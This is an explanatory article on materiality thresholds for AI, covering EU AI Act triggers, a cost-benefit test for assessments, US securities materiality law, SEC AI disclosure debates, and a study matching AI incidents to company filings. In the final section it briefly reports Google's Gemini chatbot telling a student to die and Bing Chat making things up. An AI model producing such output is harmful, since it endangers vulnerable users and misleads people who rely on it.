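# Materiality thresholds for AI: deciding which uses warrant disclosure or oversight

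## What a materiality threshold has to decide

A materiality threshold for artificial intelligence is a test of whether a particular use of AI is important enough to require disclosure or oversight. The word "material" comes from company reporting, where it describes facts that would matter to a reasonable investor. Regulators and companies have since extended the idea to cover the people an AI system affects, whether or not they own shares. Language models are now built into email, spreadsheets and recruitment software, so some such test is hard to avoid. Nobody can assess every use in depth, and readers would learn very little from a company that disclosed them all.

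A company might use one language model, under one contract, for two tasks. The communications team uses it to correct spelling in press releases. The recruitment team uses it to rank job applicants from their applications, and the recruiters mostly ring the people near the top. A spelling failure leaves a wrong word in a press release, but the ranking may be wrong in the same way every time, and suitable people then lose the chance of a job without learning why.

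Neither the use of AI nor the power of the model distinguishes correcting a press release from ranking job applicants, because the same model can do both. Governments do regulate by power: the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). But training ends before anyone uses the model to correct a press release or rank an applicant. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares thresholds of this sort, finds that all of them attach duties to training and none to inference (running a finished model). These thresholds may still suit their own purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes training compute as a stand-in for a model's capabilities, its potential for misuse and the harm it may do downstream. But training compute is a poor way to sort office uses. It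 would flag a powerful model that only corrects press releases and miss an old, cheap classifier that ranks applicants badly, even though the classifier does them as much harm as the newest model would.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish between uses by the purpose of the output and its consequences for people. They classify applicant ranking as high-risk even where recruiters can override the scores. A tool that only polishes text a person has already drafted can be exempt, even in a sensitive area such as recruitment.

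### One use, several duties

A materiality threshold can trigger any of several duties: telling investors, telling the people affected, registering the use, assessing it in advance, or having a human review the decisions. These duties serve different purposes. Telling an applicant that software ranked her gives her something to contest, but it won't stop a bad tool from launching. An advance assessment might stop the tool, but she would never hear about it. Investors have little need for either piece of information unless the money at stake is large for the company.

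EU law already imposes these duties separately. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Suppose our company is a private employer that bought its ranking software. The European Commission's page on *Article 26* says that a deployer of a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants that they are subject to it. Only deployers that are public bodies have to register. *Article 27* of the Act requires an advance assessment of effects on fundamental rights from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers in a few listed financial uses such as credit scoring. Our company is none of these, so when the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, it will have to provide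 human oversight and notify applicants, but not assess the effects on their rights. This exemption is open to dispute, because an applicant wrongly turned away by a private firm loses about as much as one wrongly turned away by a ministry.

Under the European Commission's draft, a deployer may also take on the provider's obligations if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. This could happen when recruiters start using the office chat assistant to rank people, even if no one decided to build a product.

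*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) argues that relying on securities law to protect investors and AI law to protect affected people leaves a gap, because the AI Act sends reports of serious incidents to authorities and not to the public. The paper contends that public disclosure is what gives companies a reason to reduce the risks. Even if that claim about incentives is wrong, the usefulness of a disclosure duty still depends on who receives the information.

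### What gets judged

Before applying a materiality test, a company has to decide what to apply it to, and it has at least five options. It can assess the model, which is the same whether it is used for press releases or job applicants. It can assess the system, meaning the recruitment software that contains the model, though that software may also book interview rooms. It can assess one use, such as ranking applicants for warehouse jobs, or a single decision, such as rejecting one applicant. It can also assess the whole workflow, from receiving an application to phoning the applicant.

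Assessing the parts of an AI system separately can make its use look harmless. In recruitment, one component might extract qualifications from each CV, another write a two-line summary, and a third flag gaps in employment, after which a recruiter reads the twenty files with the best summaries and no flags. Each component sounds clerical when described alone, but together they determine who gets an interview. The European Commission's draft therefore treats several AI systems as one where their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. It extends this principle to agentic systems, which carry out linked actions with some independence. The modules then lose any exemptions they might have qualified for separately.

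A threshold can also apply to the whole company, based on headcount or revenue, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against this for developers of AI models. Such a threshold could miss small firms that build very influential models (the report's example is DeepSeek) and cover large, established companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

For most purposes, the sensible default is to apply the threshold to each use of AI, considered as part of its workflow. Duties that concern one person, such as telling an applicant about an AI ranking, still have to apply to the individual decision.

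### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the fact that makes a duty apply. The easiest trigger to apply is a listed purpose. If a law lists "ranking job applicants", every tool meant for that purpose is covered, and a company can check the list before it buys anything. However, the list includes only the purposes its drafters thought of, and applying it depends on an honest description of what the tool is for.

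A threshold based on degree of influence imposes a duty when the output affects a decision enough. It covers uses that a list would miss and can exempt trivial tools in listed areas. But influence is hard to measure in advance, and it changes over time. Recruiters who read every file in January may read only the ten the software ranks highest by June, even if the software hasn't changed.

A threshold can also use a score or quantity. The California report defines a threshold this way, as a rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. Its examples from outside AI include US banks with $250 billion or more in assets and online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Numerical thresholds are quick to apply, but scrutiny jumps at the set value even though the underlying risk rises gradually, and they favour factors that people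 can count.

A threshold based on events triggers a duty only after something has gone wrong. The EU AI Act, for example, defines a serious incident as a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This approach requires no forecasting, and companies bear the cost only when an incident occurs. But it can't prevent the harm that triggers it, such as an applicant losing a job.

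*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly sorts legal provisions by whether they target a system's capabilities, its use, or a harmful result.

The duties a trigger can impose depend on when it can be assessed, which the California report calls "determination time". A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can count users only after release, when it is too late to require care over the training data. Similarly, an incident after launch can't trigger a pre-launch assessment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests triggers that a supervisor could recheck while a system runs, including whether the organisation relies on it for consequential work, whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure, and whether it operates with reduced safeguards. Laws tend to combine several kinds of trigger.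 The AI Act, for example, has a list of purposes, an exception for slight influence, a compute threshold for models and a duty to report incidents.

### Two errors and a price

A threshold can fail by excluding a consequential use (false exclusion) or including a routine one (false inclusion). A threshold of "uses AI" produces many false inclusions. A compute threshold applied to office work makes both errors, because it includes a spelling tool built on a large model and excludes an old, small classifier that ranks job applicants. Raising or lowering the figure reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better trigger.

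False inclusions are easier to notice than false exclusions. A company notices a false inclusion because somebody has to fill in a form, but a false exclusion produces no paperwork, and the people affected by it, such as rejected applicants, don't know it happened. Complaints about a threshold will therefore come mostly from companies, and a regulator who adjusts it in response to complaints will probably keep loosening it.

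False inclusion still does damage. The California report warns that overly inclusive criteria for incident reporting "risk drowning signal in noise", and it recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later. Similarly, a company reviewer with four hundred spelling tools in the queue will get to the ranking tool late or read its file carelessly.

How much assessment is worth paying for is, to a first approximation, arithmetic. Let p be the probability of serious harm, L the size of the loss, r the share of that loss which an assessment would prevent, and c the cost of assessing. Without an assessment the expected loss is p × L. With one, the total cost is p × L × (1 − r) + c. Assessing is the cheaper course when

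p × L × r > c.

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm (p) and its severity (L). A threshold also needs r and c.

In an invented example, the company receives 20,000 applications a year. Each carries a 1-in-1,000 chance that a flaw in the ranking costs a suitable applicant $10,000, and a $15,000 assessment would prevent 40% of the loss. The expected saving, p × L × r, is $4 for a single application, far less than the assessment costs. For the year's applications it is $80,000, more than five times the cost. Because the result depends on whether the unit is one application or a year of them, someone has to fix the unit before applying the inequality. For the spelling tool, 200,000 documents a year with a 1-in-10-million chance of the same loss on each give an expected saving of $80, which would justify only a minimal assessment.

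If nobody acts on the assessment, the term r is close to zero and no use passes the test, however dangerous it is. A dangerous use still needs some response, perhaps human review or a decision not to launch.

The inequality also leaves out who bears the loss, which in the example falls mostly on the applicants. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of it, through lawsuits and poor hires, the assessment is worth $8,000 to the company but costs $15,000. The company will skip it, even though it would have left everyone $65,000 better off in total. This is the difference between financial materiality, which is importance to a reasonable investor's decision, and impact materiality, which is importance to the people affected, whether or not the company pays. The inequality doesn't account for how the harm is distributed, either. The loss is $200,000 whether the twenty harmed applicants are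 spread at random or share a disability, though the two cases differ greatly under the law and in most people's sense of fairness.

Before the assessment, p is a guess. The break-even point in the example is about 1 in 5,300, but someone who had never tested the ranking tool might reasonably put p anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 20,000. That range is too wide to show whether the assessment is worth doing, and the main way to learn p is to do the assessment. The practical solution is to work in stages, with a brief check of every use and a thorough assessment wherever the brief check can't rule out serious harm.

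### Rules, standards and who applies them

A threshold can be a precise rule ("any system that ranks job applicants") or an open standard ("any system that materially influences an important decision about a person"). In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of the two. A rule costs more to write because the lawmaker must work out its content in advance. A standard costs more to use because people must interpret it before they act, and an adjudicator must settle its content afterwards when applying it to what they did. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out at little cost how it applies to them.

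A rule is worth the effort of drafting when the same case keeps coming up, because it is written once and reduces the interpretation needed each time. Thousands of employers rank applicants in much the same way, so a rule suits that use. For an agent that one firm has built into its purchasing, contracts and much of its correspondence, a rule written today would probably fit no firm next year. A standard seems the better choice there, at least until there are enough cases to base a rule on.

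The usual complaint against rules is that they cover too much and miss too much. Kaplow treats this problem as separate from the choice between deciding in advance and deciding afterwards, because it depends on how detailed the law is. "Uses AI" is a bad threshold because it is crude, but a rule can be as detailed as its drafters are willing to make it.

All this becomes harder under self-classification, where the regulated organisation decides whether its AI use passes the threshold. This arrangement is common, and the European Commission's draft makes classification the provider's responsibility, supervised by national authorities. A standard is defined through the cases adjudicators decide, but they have little reason to examine a company that concludes "our ranking tool has no material influence". If most companies reach that conclusion, the standard may stay largely undefined for years.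 The company also knows more than the supervisor about how the tool is used, such as how often recruiters depart from the ranking, and it has a reason to interpret a vague word in its own favour. A rule leaves less room for that and is easier to check from outside, though it encourages the company to describe the tool in a way that falls just outside the rule's wording.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites earlier AI policy in New York to warn that "null compliance" may be widespread when regulated companies alone decide whether a law covers them. If a company files nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it was out of scope or ignoring the law. The report therefore counts external verifiability, meaning whether anyone else could measure the same quantity, among the tests of a good threshold.

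The easiest partial remedy is to record the decisions that a use falls below the threshold. An AI register is an organisation's list of its AI uses, including those below the threshold. Adding the spelling tool with a one-sentence reason takes a few minutes and helps a later reviewer find uses that were wrongly excluded. EU law has a similar requirement for providers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shortens the entry that a provider must file in the EU database for a system it has classified as exempt, but keeps the duty to file it. The provider must still document its reasoning before launch, and national authorities should be able to ask for it.

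## Judging whether an AI use is material to investors

US courts have applied a materiality test to corporate disclosure for half a century. The test measures financial materiality only, so an applicant whom a ranking tool wrongly turns away counts only if her loss could become the company's. (Under double materiality, harm to her would be enough by itself.)

The test determines which facts are important, but a company does not have to disclose every important fact.

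### The reasonable investor

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of the voting shares of TSC Industries and placed five nominees on TSC's board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve the sale of all TSC's assets to National. Northway, a shareholder, sued, claiming that the proxy statement (the document shareholders receive before a vote) left out facts about National's control over TSC and how good the terms were.

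An appeals court had ruled that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this bar too low and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Northway had to prove that the fact would have carried real weight in a shareholder's deliberations, but not that disclosure would have changed anyone's vote.

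The change of verb matters a good deal for AI. An investor might consider almost any use of AI important, because almost any use might go wrong. A company working to that standard would have to list them all. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote the Supreme Court's opinion, feared that managers worried about liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". He also wrote that courts should resolve doubts about how critical a fact was in favour of investors, because management controls what goes into the document.

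The Court also described a material fact as one that would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to investors. Investors already assume that a press office checks its spelling with a language model, so disclosing this adds nothing to the mix. They may not know that a bank uses a language model to make its lending decisions, so disclosing that could alter the mix. A material fact can also become immaterial once newspapers have reported it.

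A judge can decide materiality without a full trial only when reasonable people couldn't disagree about it. The Court found that Northway's complaints didn't meet this standard and reversed the ruling in Northway's favour. A company can therefore seldom be certain in advance whether its own AI use is material, and has to settle for a judgment it could defend.

### Events that may never happen

Much of what investors would want to know about a company's AI is still uncertain, such as whether customers will sue or whether a fault will turn out to be expensive. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with uncertain events in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Beginning in September 1976, Combustion Engineering discussed a possible merger with Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978, its board endorsed an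 offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued.

The Court rejected Basic's argument that merger talks become material only when the parties agree in principle on price and structure. It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on the probability that the event will occur, weighed against its likely magnitude for the company as a whole. The Court took this formula from a 1968 appeals court decision, *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*.

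The Court also described evidence for each half of the test. Board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations indicate that a merger is probable, while the size of the two companies and the premium over the market price indicate its magnitude. For a faulty AI system, evidence of probability might include failed internal tests, a rising number of complaints, a letter from a regulator or a budget for repairs. Magnitude would depend on how much revenue passes through the system and what it would cost to switch it off.

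One argument for Basic's position was that news of tentative talks could mislead investors into thinking a merger was certain. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, quoting another judge's remark that it "assumes that investors are nitwits". A company relies on much the same argument when it doesn't disclose a failing AI system because the problem may turn out not to matter.

The justices accepted that a bright line is easier to follow, but objected that any test that treats one fact as always decisive must catch too much or too little. Kaplow's answer would be a more detailed rule. Such a rule is hard to write because merger talks and AI failures both vary a great deal.

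### The 5% rule of thumb

Many accountants still wanted a numerical threshold and settled on 5%. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates disclosure by US public companies, addressed this practice in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). The bulletin considers a company whose accounts overstated net income by 4%. Its managers and auditor had concluded that the error was immaterial because no item was wrong by more than 5%. The staff rejected this reasoning. A company may start by assuming that an error below 5% is unlikely to matter, but exclusive reliance on any such figure "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

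After the percentage come the circumstances. The SEC's staff listed facts that can make a small error material:

- It turns a loss into a profit, or hides a change in the trend of earnings.
- It conceals a failure to meet analysts' expectations.
- It affects compliance with regulations, or with the conditions of a loan.
- It raises managers' pay, or hides an unlawful transaction.
- It concerns a part of the business that management has described as important.

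The last of these probably matters most for AI, since a company can spend little on an AI product and still build its whole pitch to investors around it. The staff also treated managers' intentions as evidence of materiality, because managers who deliberately misstate a figure presumably believe that investors care about it.

In practice, companies depart from 5% in both directions. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson examined correspondence between companies and the SEC about accounting errors. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers called an error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin and in several periods, and they tended to admit this openly. Errors that lead to SEC correspondence may not be typical, but these cases suggest that companies can use the advice to "look at all the circumstances" to excuse a large error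 as easily as to catch a small one.

### A worked illustration

Suppose a lender with $300 million of annual pre-tax income uses a model to approve loans. Its lawyers estimate a 5% chance that a flaw in the model will cost the lender $400 million in refunds and penalties.

Expected loss: 0.05 × $400 million = $20 million

Share of income: $20 million ÷ $300 million = 6.7%

The result is above 5%, so the lender can't start by assuming that the risk is immaterial. But the risk isn't automatically material either, because the rule of thumb only gives a provisional reason to treat smaller amounts as immaterial.

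Combining the two tests this way is a heuristic, not law. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court called for balancing probability and magnitude, which needn't mean multiplying them, and the SEC staff's bulletin is about errors in accounts, not losses that may never occur. Multiplying also discards information about how large the loss could be. For this lender, a certain loss of $20 million and a 5% chance of losing $400 million have the same expected loss. But losing $20 million would make for a disappointing year, while losing $400 million would turn the year's income into a $100 million loss. Few investors would regard the two risks as equal, so the heuristic is least reliable for rare and very large losses.

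The result also depends heavily on the lawyers' guess of a 5% probability. If the probability were below 3.75%, the expected loss would be less than 5% of income.

If the probability falls to 2%, the expected loss falls to $8 million, or 2.7% of income, and without other factors to consider, the lender might reasonably leave the risk out. But if its finance director has spent the past year telling investors that the company will grow through automated lending, the same risk is probably material, because a flaw in the model undermines the reason many investors bought the shares. The risk could also be material if the terms of the lender's own debt would allow creditors to demand early repayment after a $400 million loss.

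Earlier disclosure can also change the answer in the other direction. With the same 5% chance, if the lender had described the flaw and its possible cost in full last quarter, repeating the disclosure wouldn't alter the total mix of information, even at 6.7% of income.

The SEC's staff ask companies to judge errors both individually and together, and companies should judge AI uses the same way. Suppose the lender uses one supplier's model in six products, each with a 1% chance of a $400 million loss. Each product has an expected loss of $4 million, or 1.3% of income, and would seem immaterial on its own. Together, their expected loss is $24 million, or 8% of income. That total doesn't show whether the losses would occur separately or all at once. If the products fail independently, the lender has about a 6% chance of losing at least $400 million. If they fail only together, because of a fault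 in the shared model, it has a 1% chance of losing $2.4 billion, which could put it out of business.

### Where AI belongs in a filing

Regulation S-K is the SEC's central set of rules for what companies must report outside their financial statements. It has no item devoted to AI, so AI comes in under general headings. For the lender, they might work like this:

| Item | Subject | What the lender might have to report |
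|---|---|---|
| 101 | Business | That a model now approves most of its loans, if investors need this to understand the business |
| 103 | Legal proceedings | A pending suit by rejected borrowers (a claim for damages can generally stay out if it is for no more than 10% of current assets) |
| 105 | Risk factors | How a flaw in this particular model could cause losses |
| 106 | Cybersecurity | How it manages attacks on its systems, including the model |
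| 303 | Management's discussion and analysis | Rising defaults on loans that the model approved |

Item 303 covers known uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect. A 5% chance that a flaw will have such an effect may be too remote for that item, but the flaw could still belong among the risk factors.

In June 2024, the SEC's corporate finance staff confirmed that existing requirements could apply to AI, EconoTimes reported in *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). The staff said they would look at whether a company had described its own risks and its current or planned uses of AI, and whether it had a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects. The statement created no new duties, but it suggests a quick check on a draft, which is to cover the company's name and see whether the paragraph could describe another company.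 "AI may expose us to legal and reputational harm" could appear in any company's report and gives a lender's investors no information about its loans.

### Why a company may stay silent

A company can lawfully keep even a highly material fact to itself. In *Basic*, the appeals court found that the company had no general duty to disclose its merger talks, but that whatever it said could not be "so incomplete as to mislead". The Supreme Court added in a footnote that silence isn't misleading under Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, unless the company has a duty to disclose.

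The legal scholar Langevoort (2025) regrets that footnote and calls it "pure dicta", meaning that the Court didn't need it to decide the case. He also objects that the justices borrowed the requirement from insider trading law. People who trade on a stock exchange are silent and anonymous, and Langevoort thinks the Court could have kept the rule for them separate from the rules for corporate disclosure.

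In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, even if Item 303 required the company to disclose the information. They can still sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, and the SEC can still enforce Item 303.

A lender whose loan model failed its latest accuracy test may leave that out of its disclosures if it has never discussed the model's accuracy and no item of Regulation S-K calls for the information. But if it writes that it regularly tests its models for accuracy and omits the failure, investors may have a claim. Someone checking a company's AI disclosures should therefore compare them with everything the company has said about AI, as well as the list of required items.

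One reason to let companies stay silent is that a general duty to publish every material fact at once would expose unfinished products and security weaknesses. The justices in *Basic* treated arguments about secrecy and premature disclosure as relevant to the duty to disclose, not to the definition of materiality. But allowing silence may also lead a cautious lawyer to advise a company to write less about its AI, since investors can compare every detail it volunteers with what it left out.

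### Cases on exaggerated claims

The SEC's best-known AI cases concern companies that overstated their use of AI. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle such charges, EconoTimes reported. Delphia had claimed that it used AI to analyse its clients' data and choose investments, but the SEC found that it didn't have this capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

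Both firms were advisers marketing to clients. The SEC's January 2025 charges against Presto Automation are more relevant to shareholder reporting because Presto was a listed company. It sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants and claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, but the SEC found that people had to step in on the great majority of orders. In April 2025 the agency also sued Albert Saniger, the founder of a privately held shopping app called Nate, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors were doing so by hand.

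The companies in these cases had misdescribed the product they were selling. Its importance to investors was hardly in doubt, and no one had to predict how an AI system might fail. Exaggeration is harder to pursue when AI is marginal to the business. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's view that denying a fact is enough to make it material. By the same reasoning, a boast about AI isn't material just because it is false. If a brick manufacturer describes its email filter as "AI-powered" when it runs on a list of banned words, the claim is false, but few investors would buy the company's shares because of it.

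The SEC may now be looking for omissions about AI as well as exaggerated claims. David Woodcock, its enforcement director, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). His main concern was "accurate disclosures about material information". According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the agency's lawyers are also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. If a company has said nothing about its AI use, the lawyers will need to identify a rule that required it to disclose that use.

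### A model for reporting AI failures

Companies report some events on Form 8-K because annual and quarterly reports would come too late. In 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05, which covers cybersecurity incidents and shows how an event trigger for AI might work. As adopted, the item requires a company that discovers an incident to decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material. If it is, the company has four business days from that decision to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the company. The US attorney general can postpone publication to protect national security or public safety.

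The deadline runs from the decision, which gives the company time to learn what happened, and the ban on unreasonable delay is meant to stop it from putting the decision off. But the company still makes the decision itself, so the item has the usual weakness of self-classification.

Item 1.05 covers an AI failure only when it is also a cybersecurity incident. If an intruder tampers with the lender's model and causes $400 million of bad loans, the lender has to report the incident within days. Item 1.05 doesn't apply if the same loans result from developers training the model badly.

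Extending the item to all AI failures would be difficult. A break-in usually has a date of discovery, but a model that gets slightly worse each month may not, and its owner can always say it is still investigating. A workable version would probably need to start from dated events, such as switching off a system, refunding customers or receiving a regulator's notice.

### The proposal for AI disclosure, and the case against it

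On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, a panel Congress created, recommended guidance on AI disclosure. Under the draft described in PLI's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee to Discuss Recommendations for AI Disclosure* (2025), companies would adopt a definition of AI, disclose how their boards oversee its deployment, if at all, and report how they are deploying it, along with any material effects on internal operations and consumer-facing matters.

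Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee complained of a "lack of consistency" in current disclosures, which makes companies hard to compare. *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, quotes the committee's draft as proposing to fit the guidance into existing Items 101, 103, 106 and 303 of Regulation S-K.

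In the draft, the words "if material" apply only to the reporting of effects. A company would have to give its definition of AI and describe its board's oversight even if it had no material AI use. This departs slightly from the ordinary test because investors can't tell whether a company applied the threshold sensibly unless they know what it counted as AI and who was responsible for checking.

Fourteen members voted for the recommendation, two voted against and two abstained, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*. The minutes don't name the dissenters or give their reasons.

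The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, argued at the same meeting that the agency's rules already require companies to report on AI if it is material (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies*, 2025). He also said that investors can rely on "our current principles-based rules" to learn how AI affects companies (Nelson Mullins, *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*).

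Atkins is right that the general materiality test covers AI, and the test won't go out of date when the technology changes. A separate AI item might also fill reports with paragraphs about trivial uses, such as spelling tools. But his argument doesn't answer the committee's complaint. Two lenders can each apply the test honestly and still produce disclosures that investors can't compare, because each decides for itself what counts as AI. One might include its old credit-scoring formula while the other doesn't. The committee's request that companies define AI would be easy to meet and would help, but only partly, because companies could still use different definitions as long as they stated them.

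The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) judged the committee's recommendation unlikely to lead to a rule but useful to companies as a guide to good practice.

### What the SEC did in 2026

The SEC spent 2026 trying to reduce disclosure. On January 13 it announced a comprehensive review of Regulation S-K. DLA Piper's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K* (2026) reports Atkins's argument that the regulation had grown so broad that immaterial information may obscure the facts investors need. Atkins was applying Justice Marshall's worry about trivial information to the SEC's own rules. In February he called for the "minimum effective dose" of regulation, grounded in financial materiality, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026).

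Several proposals followed:

- In May the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, as Mealey's reported in *SEC Proposes Amendments To Allow Semiannual Reporting By Companies On New Forms* (2026).
- On May 19 it proposed extending its lighter disclosure requirements to most public companies, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States SEC proposes significant public offering reforms* (2026).
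- In the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), it proposed to withdraw its climate rules, which require one particular kind of information from companies.
- On November 13 it proposed to revise Item 402 of Regulation S-K, which covers executive pay. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing requirements stay in force for now.

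None of these proposals is aimed at AI, and the general items of Regulation S-K still govern AI disclosures. But the change to reporting dates could delay them. A lender that replaces its loan model in February and reports twice a year might not have to describe the change until the summer, unless another rule required it to disclose the change sooner. When companies report less often, investors depend more on rules that require disclosure after specific events, and no such rule covers AI failures in general.

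President Trump said in late November that the SEC planned to make the term "super intelligence" mandatory in place of "AI", according to Bramwell (2026), in *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term*. Faisal (2026), in *Trump Says SEC Will Make 'Super Intelligence' Mandatory in Place of 'AI'*, noted that the SEC had issued no such rule. A mandatory term wouldn't supply the definition that the advisory committee wanted, and it could make disclosures more exaggerated by forcing companies to describe even a simple credit-scoring formula as super intelligence.

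In a December 3 statement, "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting", the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that managers who use AI to prepare financial reports remain responsible for the accuracy of the accounts and for the internal controls over them, and can't pass that responsibility to a technology supplier. Targeted News Service carried the statement, and the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 reported his remarks in *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026). The materiality test can therefore apply to some routine office tools. If a model that sorts invoices books next year's sales in this year's accounts, the company has a misstatement to assess under the 1999 bulletin, whoever built the model.

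If the review of Regulation S-K replaces specific requirements with general ones, companies will have to make more of these judgements. National Law Review (2026) advises them to tighten their records of why they did or didn't disclose something. For the lender's loan model, one page would be enough to record the estimated probability and loss, the circumstances that might outweigh the percentage, the other products that share the model, and what the company has already told investors about it. The page should be dated, because if the flaw costs $400 million, a court will want to know what the lender knew when it decided not to disclose it.

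## What investor disclosure leaves out

*Whose Risks Count?* tests how often investor filings disclose the harm that AI does to other people. It compares incidents in which AI hurt someone with what the companies behind the AI had told investors.

### Matching incidents to filings

The researchers collected 9,001 incidents, recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, from three public databases that rely on media coverage. They also gathered 18,229 filings by 328 companies that report to the SEC and had provided or deployed the AI in at least one incident. They sorted the incidents, and the AI risks mentioned in the filings, into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository. A filing matches an incident if it mentions the same type of risk, so a warning about discrimination matches an incident involving a biased hiring tool even if the company never mentioned hiring.

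For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could check both the filings in force when the incident began and the next regular filing.

| Outcome | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Risk type disclosed afterwards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

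Two incidents involving Alphabet in November 2024 show the difference. In one, a student asked Google's Gemini chatbot for homework help, and it told the student to die. Alphabet had written in its January 2024 annual report that its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content", so the incident counts as covered. Its next annual report added nothing about harmful content to the list of AI risks. The only new item was about rights of publicity.

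In the other incident, independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms, which threatened press freedom and much of the outlets' income. Alphabet disclosed no risk of this type before or after the incident, so it counts as missed. The sums at stake were presumably tiny for Alphabet.

Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures (AI malfunctions, false information and successful attacks) but only 2% of social system harms (disinformation, mass surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power). Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

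Disclosure also varies with a company's role. Companies that only provided the AI had disclosed the risk type in advance for 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only deployed it. An employer that buys its ranking software is in the deployer group.

A company can leave an incident out of its disclosures without breaking the rules. In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon named no harm from AI in its annual reports before or after the accident. An accident of that size probably wouldn't matter to a reasonable investor in Amazon, so the company may have applied the legal test correctly. Under impact materiality, however, the omission looks like a false exclusion.

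### How far to trust the matching

The language model Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident and every relevant passage in the filings, and a smaller model from the same developer relabelled samples. The researchers measured agreement between the main model and a human coder using Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages. Agreement was high, but the samples are small and two models from one developer may make the same errors.

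The definition of a match is broad, and a stricter one would find more missed incidents. Two models reread 94 covered incidents beside the matching passages, and each judged that the passage described the kind of harm that occurred in 89 of them. But the main model classified 43 of those passages as being about the company's AI in general or a different system. For example, Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering Bing Chat making things up in long conversations.

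A looser test finds fewer:

| What counts as a match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of risk (24 types) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same broad area of risk (7 areas) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The researchers reasonably object that with seven areas, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as disclosing damage to the information ecosystem. Still, the fall from 98% to 58% shows that the size of the gap depends heavily on how finely one divides the harms. Its direction is more reliable, since companies miss social system harms more often at every level of detail. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

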